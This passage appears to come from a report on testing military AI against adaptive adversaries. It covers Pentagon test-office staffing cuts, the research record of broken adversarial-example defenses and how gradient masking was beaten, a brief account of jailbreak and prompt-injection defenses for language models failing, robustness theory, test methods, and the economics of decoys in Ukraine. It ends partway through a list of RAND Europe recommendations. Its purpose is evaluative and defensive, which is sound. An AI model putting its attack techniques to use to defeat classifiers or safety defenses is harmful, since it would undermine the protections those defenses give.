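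The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. There were 2.1 programs per authorized civilian post before the staff cuts and 3.8 afterwards. The increase is smaller when measured from the 82 civilians the office actually employed before the cuts, who had 3.2 programs each, but that comparison leaves out the lost contractors. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, not because of the cuts.

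Two of GAO's findings bear directly on attacks against AI. Staff reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, one of SABER's main methods. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route to the field. Staff warned that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests the law requires. AI systems that change every few months are natural candidates for this route, though the figures don't show how many of the 110 programs use AI.

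Even with its old staff, the office might have missed many AI weapons. The law requires its oversight when research and development will cost more than $525 million in 2020 dollars, or procurement more than $3 billion, according to Defense News' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). A cheap attack drone with a camera and a small model could fall far below those thresholds and go without oversight unless officials chose to add it.

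Hegseth's answer to his critics is that slow delivery is itself a danger. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. This argument has some merit for AI, because a drone that passes two years of tests may face an enemy who has since changed his jamming and decoys. The former officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but said the cuts put independent oversight at risk.

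Several unnamed sources questioned the official reason for the cuts, telling Defense News that they were partly a reaction to the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defense project. GAO found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undiscovered faults, but did not identify a case in which this had happened.

A commentary published in War on the Rocks in August 2026 argues that the US military is adopting AI faster than it can test it. The Pentagon now requires its staff to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, while the office meant to develop AI testing has lost people to buyouts. According to the commentary, the department relies on test results from the companies that sell the models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but Congress has yet to fund them, according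 to the commentary.

Most of this concerns generative AI, which neither SABER nor the defenses against patches and decoys address. The exception is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets in imagery. In the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These results, the most recent public figures, date from 2024 and didn't involve an enemy trying to fool the system, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist deception today.

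Autonomous vehicles are also moving towards use. In a demonstration at Fort Knox, four RACER vehicles searched together for simulated enemies, and a human operator approved a simulated rocket shot at a target about 300 yards away. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that testers considered the vehicles ready for missions such as carrying ammunition. If SABER's first exercise uses the same type of vehicle, the army could put it into service before the red team completes its attacks on it.

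The evidence that testing lags behind adoption is therefore strong on staffing and weaker on results. GAO's figures show a smaller office with more work per person, and DARPA says that nobody has a mature way to test battlefield AI against an enemy. No public evidence shows that a fielded American system has failed because an enemy deceived its AI. Such failures could be rare or secret, or nobody may have looked for them.

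Outsiders will now find it harder to settle the question, because in 2026 the test office removed its annual reports from public view, including old ones that had been online for years. An official said adversaries could use AI to search them for weaknesses in American weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation, and critics see the removal as another way to reduce oversight.

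The official reason for secrecy is more convincing for red-team findings than for annual reports. A precise account of which pattern slowed which vehicle would help an enemy immediately. Disclosing only that a vehicle failed its test would help the enemy much less, and Congress and allied forces could still use that result to decide whether to buy the vehicle.

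## Why adaptive attackers keep defeating defenses

SABER gives a red team nine months to study one vehicle and improve its attacks. Since 2017, academic researchers have tested published defenses in a similar way, usually with access to the source code, and have broken most of them. They have also tried to explain why so many defenses fail, in some cases with mathematical proofs, but some of the proofs' assumptions fit military sensors badly.

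### The record since 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject and defeated them all. Against an attacker who knew the method, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

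One defense trained a network on handwritten digits with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of them when the attacker didn't know about the defense. An attacker who did know succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% more.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defenses from a leading machine learning conference, all of which their inventors claimed were robust to white-box attacks. They broke six completely and one partly while staying within the perturbation budgets the inventors had set. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

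In 2017 almost no researchers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defenses they selected from recent conferences, using only known techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Their designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

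Athalye and his co-authors covered every defense at the conference that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected, so these counts don't come from picking weak defenses. The record, however, leaves out anything that armed forces have developed in secret.

Defenses for language models have fared no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses meant to stop people from tricking the models into giving harmful answers or obeying planted instructions. Most of the defenses' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team also ran a contest in which over 500 entrants together succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed list of known attacks succeeded in none.

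Vision defenses still fail in the same way. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see on web pages. An attacker who knew which cleaning method the agent used removed most of the method's benefit. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found the same flaw in defenses meant to keep attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. The inventors of those defenses had tested them only against fixed attacks.

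The table shows robust accuracy for some of these defenses. Athalye and his co-authors ran the 2018 tests, and Tramèr and colleagues ran the 2020 test.

| Defense | Year of retest | Under a weaker attack | Under an attack aimed at the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding pixel values as rows of digits | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Redrawing the image with a generator | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
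| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Keeping only each layer's largest outputs, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| JPEG compression | 2026 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Adding random noise | 2026 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The 2026 figures come from only 60 web pages, so each could be off by several points, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

### How a hidden gradient fails

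Attacks such as PGD rely on the gradient to choose how to change each pixel. A defense can make the gradient useless and leave the underlying weakness in place, which researchers call gradient masking. Seven of the nine defenses from 2018 did this. The first two rows of the table come from one of them, called thermometer encoding, which failed in five steps:

1. **The defense hides the gradient.** It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction. At 0.71 the seventh digit suddenly flips.
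2. **The first attack fails.** The inventors wrote an attack that worked on the digits. With a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it left the network 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adding adversarial training raised this to 80%, far above the best figures of the time.
3. **A warning sign appears.** Adversarial examples built against a different network cut the 80% to 67%. An attack made without access to the defended network had done more damage than one made with full access, which shouldn't happen if the stronger attacker is using the access well.
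4. **The new attackers substitute a smooth approximation.** Athalye and his co-authors replaced each digit with a number that rises steadily once the pixel passes the threshold. For a brightness of 0.66, the first six numbers are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the rest are zero. They still used the real code to get the network's answer, and used the smooth version only to compute the gradient.
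5. **The defense collapses.** Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and from 80% to 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone scored 47%, so the encoding had made the network worse. It had trained against the weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

The attacker's approximation of the gradient can be crude, because its errors tend to average out over many steps. Against JPEG compression, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the compression weren't there, since the compressed image looks almost the same as the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use an image generator to remove it, along with any attack. These purifiers alter even clean images considerably.

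Diffusion purifiers are therefore harder to test, and their early scores are doubtful. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the first one's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%. But *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) cites later experiments in which the method used to compute its gradients tended to overstate robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, adds that some test programs had computed gradients through such purifiers incorrectly.

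A network can also hide its gradient by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in networks that classify marks on ballots. Suppose a network's raw score for the correct class is 20 points above its score for the other class. The probability of the correct class is then 99.9999998%, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 100%, so the computed loss and its gradient are both zero. An attack that uses a different loss can avoid this problem. An undefended but overconfident ATR network could pass a standard attack test for the same reason.

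### Moving first and staying within a budget

Defenders usually have to publish or field a defense before attackers respond to it. The attacker then needs only one way past it, while the defender needs every possible attack to fail. This asymmetry explains much of why defenses keep failing, but adversarial training was subject to it too and has held up for years. Moving first is a disadvantage mainly when the defense depends on the attacker not understanding it.

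Military attackers sometimes have to commit first too. Once an army has painted a pattern on a thousand vehicles, it can't change the pattern without repainting them. A defender who photographs one of the vehicles can add the pattern to the training images, and so move last until the army repaints.

Another common explanation is that real attackers ignore the mathematical budget. This can't account for the record above, because the researchers in 2018 and 2020 kept to the budgets that the defenses' inventors had chosen, but it does explain why a defense that survives such tests may still fail in the field. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case the models did worse than random guessing, even when training had improved their average performance. An enemy with paint, nets and reflectors has a similar range of choices,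 so this explanation is probably the most important for military sensors.

### The data that robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, each image is its class's fixed average image with bell-curve noise added to every pixel.

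Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel averages +1 or −1 for a tank and the opposite for a truck, with noise of standard deviation 5. Any one pixel barely distinguishes the two, but a classifier can combine all 10,000. A linear classifier that uses one tank image as its weights gives a new tank an average score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is more than 99.9% accurate.

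But those weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.1. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 × 4.1 × 10,000 ≈ 10,000, reducing it to about zero. If the classifier instead averages 100 labelled images, most of the noise in the weights cancels and their average size falls to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,500, and the classifier still recognises nearly every tank.

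In this model, the extra data needed grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so an image with 100 times as many pixels needs about ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on every CIFAR-10 image it had trained on, but on only 47% of new ones. The later gains from huge synthetic training sets also fit this account.

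The number of extra examples robust learning needs depends on how the data are distributed, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also concludes. When every pixel is either black or white, for example, a classifier can round each value to erase small changes, so robust learning needs no extra examples.

Radar images don't match either model exactly. Their noise doesn't follow a simple bell curve, and a vehicle's echo changes with the viewing angle, so no single average image represents it. Still, the basic concern applies strongly to radar because labelled images are scarce. Rounding would help little against reflectors, because their echoes are bright enough to remain after it.

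### Geometry in high dimensions

Other theorems concern the space of all possible images, in which each pixel is a separate dimension. Nearly every point in a large region of this space lies close to the region's edge. If a classifier labels a region "tank", most images in it may therefore need only a small change to get a different label.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied artificial data in which the two classes lie on two spheres, one inside the other. It proved that any model's error rate limits how far, on average, a data point can be from the nearest misclassified point, so a model that makes even a few ordinary mistakes on this data must be easy to attack.

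Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For changes of total length ε in the L2 sense, at least this share of a class is either misclassified already or open to attack:

1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is packed. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images, and larger if the class is concentrated in a small part of them. The formula applies to any class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the space.

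With 10,000 pixels, U = 1 and ε = 1 (a typical change of 1% of the brightness range per pixel), the formula gives 99.97% for any classifier. But U = 1 means the class spreads evenly over all possible images, so it would look like television static. If each pixel in a class instead stays within half of its range, U is 2^10,000, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 33. That changes a typical pixel by a third of its full range, which a person would easily notice.

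So the theorem is correct but may have little bearing on real photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes another proof that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class is concentrated enough. Humans also recognise most slightly altered photographs, which is another reason for doubt.

A large number of pixels does not by itself make networks easy to fool either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical ones, and proved that this did not fundamentally change how easily an attack could succeed. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although both kinds of image contain about the same number of values. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs.

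For radar and infrared images, nobody knows U. Close-ups of one vehicle type from a narrow range of angles are probably quite concentrated, while overhead views of whole towns are not. The theorems also assume that an attacker can change any pixel, which an enemy with one patch or reflector can't do. In the version that covers changes to only a few pixels, changing 300 pixels out of 10,000 would almost always be enough for a class with U = 1, but the attacker has to be able to choose those pixels anywhere in the image.

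*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) assumes that the network's weights are random and makes no assumptions about the images. A fielded ATR network has trained weights, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

### Why detecting an attack is so hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that spotting a tampered image is only slightly easier than working out what it originally showed. A detector that copes with changes up to size ε can be used to build a classifier that copes with changes up to half that size.

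Suppose an attacker changes a tank image by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label must be "tank", and the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. The original tank image is one, so the search always succeeds. Every image searched lies within ε of the original, so the detector either labels it "tank" or rejects it. The first accepted image therefore gives the right answer.

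The classifier would take far too long to search every image in practice, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers today more than computing time does, so a claim about a detector is probably mistaken if it implies an extraordinarily good classifier. He checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% at a given budget implied a matching classifier with 75% accuracy, when the best known one had 30%.

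The proof requires a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and patches break this rule. If the attacker puts a patch on the left of an image and the search adds one on the right, the result differs from the original by two separate patches, which the detector may not be able to handle. The theorem therefore covers faint changes to a whole image but not patches, which matter more to armies. It also doesn't cover decoys, because they are not altered images of a real tank.

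It also compares a detector and a classifier that receive the same data. Adding a radar to a camera can still help because the radar provides new information, though a classifier could use that information too.

### Defenses that have survived

Adversarial training is still robust within its perturbation budget, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) acknowledges, though better attacks have lowered some of its scores. *Auto-ART* warns that even TRADES, a version of adversarial training, can hide gradients under some settings, which makes it look more robust than it is.

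Certificates are proofs, so they hold within their limits. For changes spread over a whole image, however, those limits usually cover only ones too small for a person to see.

Some newer defenses may also be sound. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress an image and rebuild it. One model that hid its gradients collapsed under adaptive attack. Two others, which rebuild images with realistic detail, lost only a little accuracy, even to attacks that used their true gradients. That is a good sign, but a single evaluation proves little, since many defenses passed their first one and were later broken.

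The record of broken defenses also comes from stronger attackers than most armies will face. Tramèr and colleagues had the source code for all thirteen defenses and could run thousands of trials on each. They note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An enemy who paints a tank to fool a drone has to repaint it for each new attempt, and often can't tell whether the pattern worked, since the tank may have survived only because no drone came. This slows the enemy's learning, but captured equipment can restore much of the missing feedback.

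### What a credible test includes

A test should begin with a precise claim, because nobody can check a claim like "robust to camouflage". Athalye and his co-authors recommend stating the accuracy, how much the attacker can change and what access the attacker has. A military claim might be that a system finds 80% of a certain tank type from 300 to 1,000 metres when the enemy has the model's weights and can cover up to two square metres of each tank. Testers should also report results for an enemy without the weights, but those results can't replace that figure.

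Standard attacks such as AutoAttack come next. They are cheap and, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes, already expose many weak defenses. The testers should then look for signs of a hidden gradient:

- a one-step attack does more damage than one with many steps
- a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one
- accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit
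- random changes find mistakes that the gradient-based attack missed
- a larger budget doesn't raise the attacker's success

Any of these suggests that the attack is broken, so its score says little about the defense.

After that, somebody has to design an attack for this specific defense. Tramèr and colleagues insist that software can't automate this step, and none of their methods alone would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. They advise starting with the simplest attack that targets the whole system, running it for enough steps, and then trying other methods. The testers should be independent of the inventors, since the inventors of nearly all thirteen defenses had tried adaptive attacks and still missed the weakness.

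Testers can also overstate robustness by reporting only the strongest attack. Suppose one attack fools the model on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 different ones. The stronger attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an enemy who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 30%. The sample must be large enough to compare defenses, too. *NADD* (2026), which tests a diffusion purifier, uses only 512 images because strong attacks on such systems take so much computing. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank two similar defenses.

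For a military system, the test also has to include physical objects seen through the real sensor, and testers have to repeat it whenever developers change the defense. Field trials are expensive, but a first adaptive attack on the software can take only hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on a defense that plants weaknesses in a network as traps. The attack took two and a half hours from first opening the code to breaking the defense, about the usual time for such work.

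## Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

A defense that an enemy can break may still be worth having if breaking it costs the enemy more than it gains from the deception. This strategy is called cost imposition. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Pentagon use robust models and sensor fusion to "vastly increase the resource costs" of an attack. Those costs include money, time, skill and the risk of exposure during preparation. The strategy's weakness is that some deceptions gain so much that they are worth trying even if they rarely work.

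### When a decoy pays for itself

A deception pays on average if

chance of success × value gained > cost of preparation and delivery.

The attacker here is whoever deceives the recognition system, including an army that sets out decoys to protect its own launchers. The defender is the army whose system has to detect the deception.

In Ukraine, decoys can cost far less than the missiles they are meant to draw. Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian air force spokesman, says in Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M* that a drivable decoy vehicle costs $10,000 to $25,000. Inflatech's decoys, which add a heat source and a radar echo, cost $10,000 to $100,000, according to Sawt Beirut's *Czech company sees boom in market for fake tanks, HIMARS*. Decoys are often meant to draw an Iskander ballistic missile, which costs up to $4 million according to Ihnat and $1 million to $3 million according to a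 decoy maker who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda.

The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* that no reliable public figures exist for the prices of Russian missiles. Published estimates for the Kalibr cruise missile range from $1 million to $6.5 million, and CSIS thinks the highest estimate is wrong.

The break-even chance, or how often a decoy must draw a shot to pay for itself, is the decoy's cost divided by the weapon's price. The table assumes that the enemy can use each decoy only once. The $10,000 weapon is an armed Gerbera drone.

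| Decoy | Drawing a $10,000 drone | Drawing a $1 million missile | Drawing a $3 million missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood howitzer, $1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Drivable vehicle, $10,000 | 100% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Several signatures, $100,000 | Never pays | 10% | 3.3% |

A force that fires $3 million missiles would have to reject the $10,000 decoy more than 99.7% of the time to make it unprofitable. No recognition system described so far comes close to that against good decoys. If the force attacks with $10,000 drones instead, the decoy at best breaks even, however poor the recognition is.

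The money an attacker wastes on a decoy is only part of the decoy's value. Ihnat says the point is not really money, because Russia can't fire a wasted missile at real equipment or people. Ukrainska Pravda's source says military experts believe good use of decoys cuts equipment losses by 30% to 50%, but nobody appears to have checked this estimate. Édouard Maurin, a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now sells decoys, says they also give forces freedom of action. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a fake radio call for help from a trench. Within two minutes, two Russian soldiers came out to check, which showed that the enemy held the position. The call cost almost nothing and didn't need to draw fire to be useful.

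Some decoys have clearly paid for themselves. Ukrainska Pravda cites a Washington Post report that Russia fired at least ten Kalibr missiles, worth at least $10 million at the low end of their price range, at fake HIMARS launchers in the decoys' first week of use. Other cases are less certain. The Kyiv Post reported in 2024 that a $3 million Iskander missile had hit an inflatable rocket launcher, but the claim came from a blogger.

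### How each defense changes the sum

A second sensor gives the enemy another signature to copy. Suppose a $10,000 decoy fools a camera 40% of the time and draws a $3 million missile when it does. The average gain is $1.2 million. If adding radar cuts the success rate to 2%, the gain falls to $60,000, which is still six times the decoy's cost. The enemy can also buy the $100,000 version, which gains an average of $900,000 if it works 30% of the time. In that case, radar reduces the enemy's profit by about a third, from $1.19 million to $800,000, but deception remains profitable.

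Copying more signatures makes decoys harder to design as well as more expensive. An Inflatech representative says in Radio Prague International's *It's still just like a toy* that heat and radar signatures have to improve together to fool multispectral cameras, while the decoys also have to become lighter. But the attacker doesn't need the best decoys everywhere. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested protecting new Archer howitzers with three inflatable decoys, three plywood ones and three high-precision ones.

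**Different models and frequent updates** matter more against patterns. Suppose an army spends $500,000 to find a pattern that hides vehicles from drones, and another $500,000 to paint it on 100 vehicles. While the pattern works, it saves a $1 million vehicle every two weeks, a gain of $500,000 a week. These figures are invented, but they show what the defender can change:

| What the defender does | Gain per week | Weeks the pattern works | Total gain | Profit or loss |
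|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one model and updates it after four weeks | $500,000 | 4 | $2 million | $1 million profit |
| Runs three models, of which the pattern fools one | $167,000 | 4 | $0.67 million | $0.33 million loss |
| Runs one model and updates it after one week | $500,000 | 1 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million loss |

Lower transfer and faster updates can therefore work where an extra signature did not in the decoy example, because the enemy has to pay $1 million before gaining anything. SABER records how much time and money its red team needs for an attack. If DARPA published those figures, they could replace the invented ones.

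The enemy will also compare the pattern with other ways of getting the same result, so a defense imposes extra cost only if it raises the price of the cheapest method that still works. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective than adversarial patterns. If a $2,000 net hides a truck as well as a more expensive pattern, doubling the pattern's price imposes no extra cost. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes a similar point about hacking, which is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model if the enemy can get into the network.

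### Copies and captured drones

Finding a pattern is expensive, but the attacker can spread that cost over many vehicles. The $500,000 design cost in the example comes to $500 per vehicle for 1,000 vehicles. But the attacker still has to paint every vehicle, and repaint it whenever the defender's update defeats the pattern. Painting is therefore the part of the cost that the defender can impose repeatedly. This works less well against electronic decoys, which the attacker may be able to change with new software.

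Copying an attack is even more effective against a fleet that shares one model, because every system has the same weakness. But a shared model is also faster to repair, since one corrected version fixes the whole fleet. Zhang and colleagues consider it often trivial to update a model against a specific attack once somebody has detected it. A force can limit the shared weakness and still repair it quickly by running a few different models and keeping them all easy to update, though drones stored in crates near the front may miss the updates.

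An enemy that captures a drone can test patterns on it as often as it likes without the defender seeing them. Armed forces do capture working systems. *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine recovered an undamaged Geran-3, a jet-powered Russian drone, in September 2025. Russian troops also captured a decoy, a mock-up of a Sentinel radar, after the Ukrainian retreat from Avdiivka, and could have used it to learn how fakes differ from real radars.

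Zhang and colleagues considered a defense they call shelved models. The force splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and fields only one. If the enemy steals that model, the force replaces it with one from the shelf, and the enemy's white-box attack becomes a weaker black-box attack. The team concluded that this usually does more harm than good, because models trained on less data are weaker and easier to attack. The benefit is also small at most, since secrecy only slightly protected the network in the same team's experiment.

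Updating the model with images of the enemy's latest pattern is probably a better answer. A captured drone contains the model from the day it was lost, so an enemy who tests patterns on it privately learns how to beat an old version. Updating helps only if the new version differs in more than its random starting weights, since attacks transferred well between RAND's two similar models.

### Accepting long odds

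An attacker may accept a very low success rate. Volunteers in western Ukraine cut the cost of a fake anti-tank missile launcher to about $26 and sent up to 200 to the front. At that price, the decoys would be worth making unless the enemy ignored almost all of them. Improving recognition from 95% to 99% wouldn't change the volunteers' decision.

The defender can respond by spending less per shot. Maurin puts the cost of a Russian decoy drone at under $10,000 and that of a Western air-defense missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine developed interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs $2,500. Even if a defender needs three Stings to bring down a $9,000 decoy, the sender has spent more. The sender may still benefit if the decoys keep the crews busy while an armed drone gets through.

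Ukrainska Pravda's source warns that careless use of dummies also endangers the real equipment nearby, because it makes the enemy scout more thoroughly before firing. Russian forces have placed obvious dummy weapons close to well-hidden working ones, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. Drone crews who know this have a reason to search the trees around an obvious dummy.

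Maurin argues that even a rejected decoy uses up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity. He calls this a hypothesis, and his company would benefit if it were true. The hypothesis is plausible for analysts, who need minutes for each alert, but less so for software that takes milliseconds per image.

### What the defender pays

Defenses also burden the defender, even when nobody attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that other system design choices may remove the risk more cheaply than current defenses do. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* notes that shielding a cheap system adds cost and weight and reduces its endurance.

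Missed targets can be the largest cost. In the earlier example, three sensors each recognise 90% of real targets and mistake 20% of decoys for real ones. Among 100 real launchers and 100 decoys, a force relying on one sensor fires at 90 launchers and 20 decoys. If it requires all three to agree, it fires at about 73 launchers and one decoy. This saves about 36 missiles, worth $109 million at $3 million each, but 17 more launchers survive. Assuming every missile hits, the stricter rule therefore loses more than it saves if each launcher is worth more than about $6.4 million.

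The force can avoid much of this loss by being more cautious with expensive weapons than with cheap ones. On price alone, a $3 million missile is worth firing at a $5 million launcher only if the launcher is at least 60% likely to be real. For a $10,000 drone, the threshold is 0.2%. Nobody should act on a threshold that low where the object might be a civilian truck, because the calculation leaves out the people inside. But where no civilians are present, an army with cheap weapons wastes little money by firing at dummies.

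The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Taking a second look matters little when a parked howitzer will still be there in ten minutes, but it may mean losing the chance to strike a launcher that is about to drive away. A force can reserve slow checks for targets that will stay in place.

### How fast each side adapts

Zhang and colleagues compare attacks on AI to the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side repeatedly defeated the other's devices. The advantage went to the side that was quickest to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a new one. For AI, they estimate that a fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install, and that training personnel takes weeks. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely, depending on luck and how often people spot-check the system.

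A defender can shorten that time cheaply by having analysts check a random sample of images. Suppose a hidden vehicle appears in ten images a day, and a person would spot it in any of them. If analysts check 1% of all images, they have about a 10% chance of finding it each day, so finding it takes ten or eleven days on average. If they check 5%, it takes two or three days. In the painted-vehicle example, finding the vehicle sooner could turn the army's profit into a loss.

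The enemy's preparation time matters just as much. If the enemy needs six weeks to find and paint a new pattern, and the defender needs three weeks to notice and fix the weakness, patterns work a third of the time. Cutting the defender's time to one week reduces this to a seventh. But if the enemy has the next pattern ready before the old one fails, it may lose only the time it takes to repaint.

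Adaptation in the war in Ukraine has happened at uneven speeds. People on the ground learned to recognise decoy drones by sound in about six months, according to Ihnat. Russia also responded to the cheap interceptors with faster, jet-powered drones. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that these drones lack the low price that made the earlier Gerans so useful, and that Ukraine can shoot them down but might need billions to do so at scale. Mukhina puts the cost of intercepting one at $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. Ukraine had held an intact example for about a year by then, so understanding a weapon does not guarantee a cheap way to counter it.

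Small changes can also be effective. Since December 2025 Russia has fitted some Shahed drones with mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile, while others reportedly carry real ones, according to Dagens' *Russian drones now carry fake missiles to confuse defenses*. A Ukrainian defense ministry adviser said the aim was to intimidate pilots and attract attention. This is second-hand reporting, but the tactic makes sense because a few real missiles make the fakes harder to ignore.

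Longer-range weapons increase the demand for decoys. The drone that hit the mock F-16 in January 2026 struck about 200 kilometres behind the front, and Večernji list expects Ukraine to need many more fakes as such drones reach more airfields. Ukraine can also use real F-16s that no longer fly as decoys. Better shape recognition would not expose these, but their lack of engine heat might.

Defenders need recent images of what the enemy is doing to update their models. In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military models on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Maurin expects a new fake signature to work mainly at first exposure, because a classifier trained on confirmed examples will label it correctly afterwards. If so,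 shared data shortens the life of each decoy design for every army that uses it. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) lists faster competition to adapt among the trends changing military deception. None of these sources reports how long it takes to replace an AI model with a corrected one after it is first deceived, which is the figure that matters most to the cost argument.

### RAND Europe on credibility and escalation

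Comparing prices means looking at each deception separately, but attacks on military AI can also affect how governments judge one another. RAND Europe examined this for the British Foreign Office in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026. The study used five scenarios and covered attacks that disrupt or manipulate military systems and critical infrastructure, a much wider range than patches and decoys. Its summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, gives five findings.

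The first concerns credibility. If allies and enemies believe that British AI systems are vulnerable, they will have less confidence in British defence, even if they are wrong. An enemy could therefore benefit from one publicised success even if the military gain didn't justify the expense. The second is that attacks on AI may shift the advantage towards the offence. The decoy prices don't settle this, since Ukraine uses cheap fakes to protect its launchers while Russia uses them to get armed drones through air defences.

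The study also warns that a government may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction, or to identify who was responsible, which could lead to miscalculation and mistrust. An attack with a low success rate is even harder to distinguish from a malfunction. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of vehicles and a pattern raises that to 15%. In 50 encounters, the defender would expect five misses without the pattern and seven or eight with it, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. The enemy gains little, but the defender may be unable to prove there was an attack.

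The other two findings are that easier access to the technology strengthens non-state groups, which makes attacks even harder to attribute, and that links between conventional and nuclear command systems raise the risk of an accidental attack on the nuclear ones. In the nuclear case, the harm an attack could do has almost nothing to do with how much the attacker spent.

RAND Europe recommends that governments:

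- include attacks on AI in international talks on military AI
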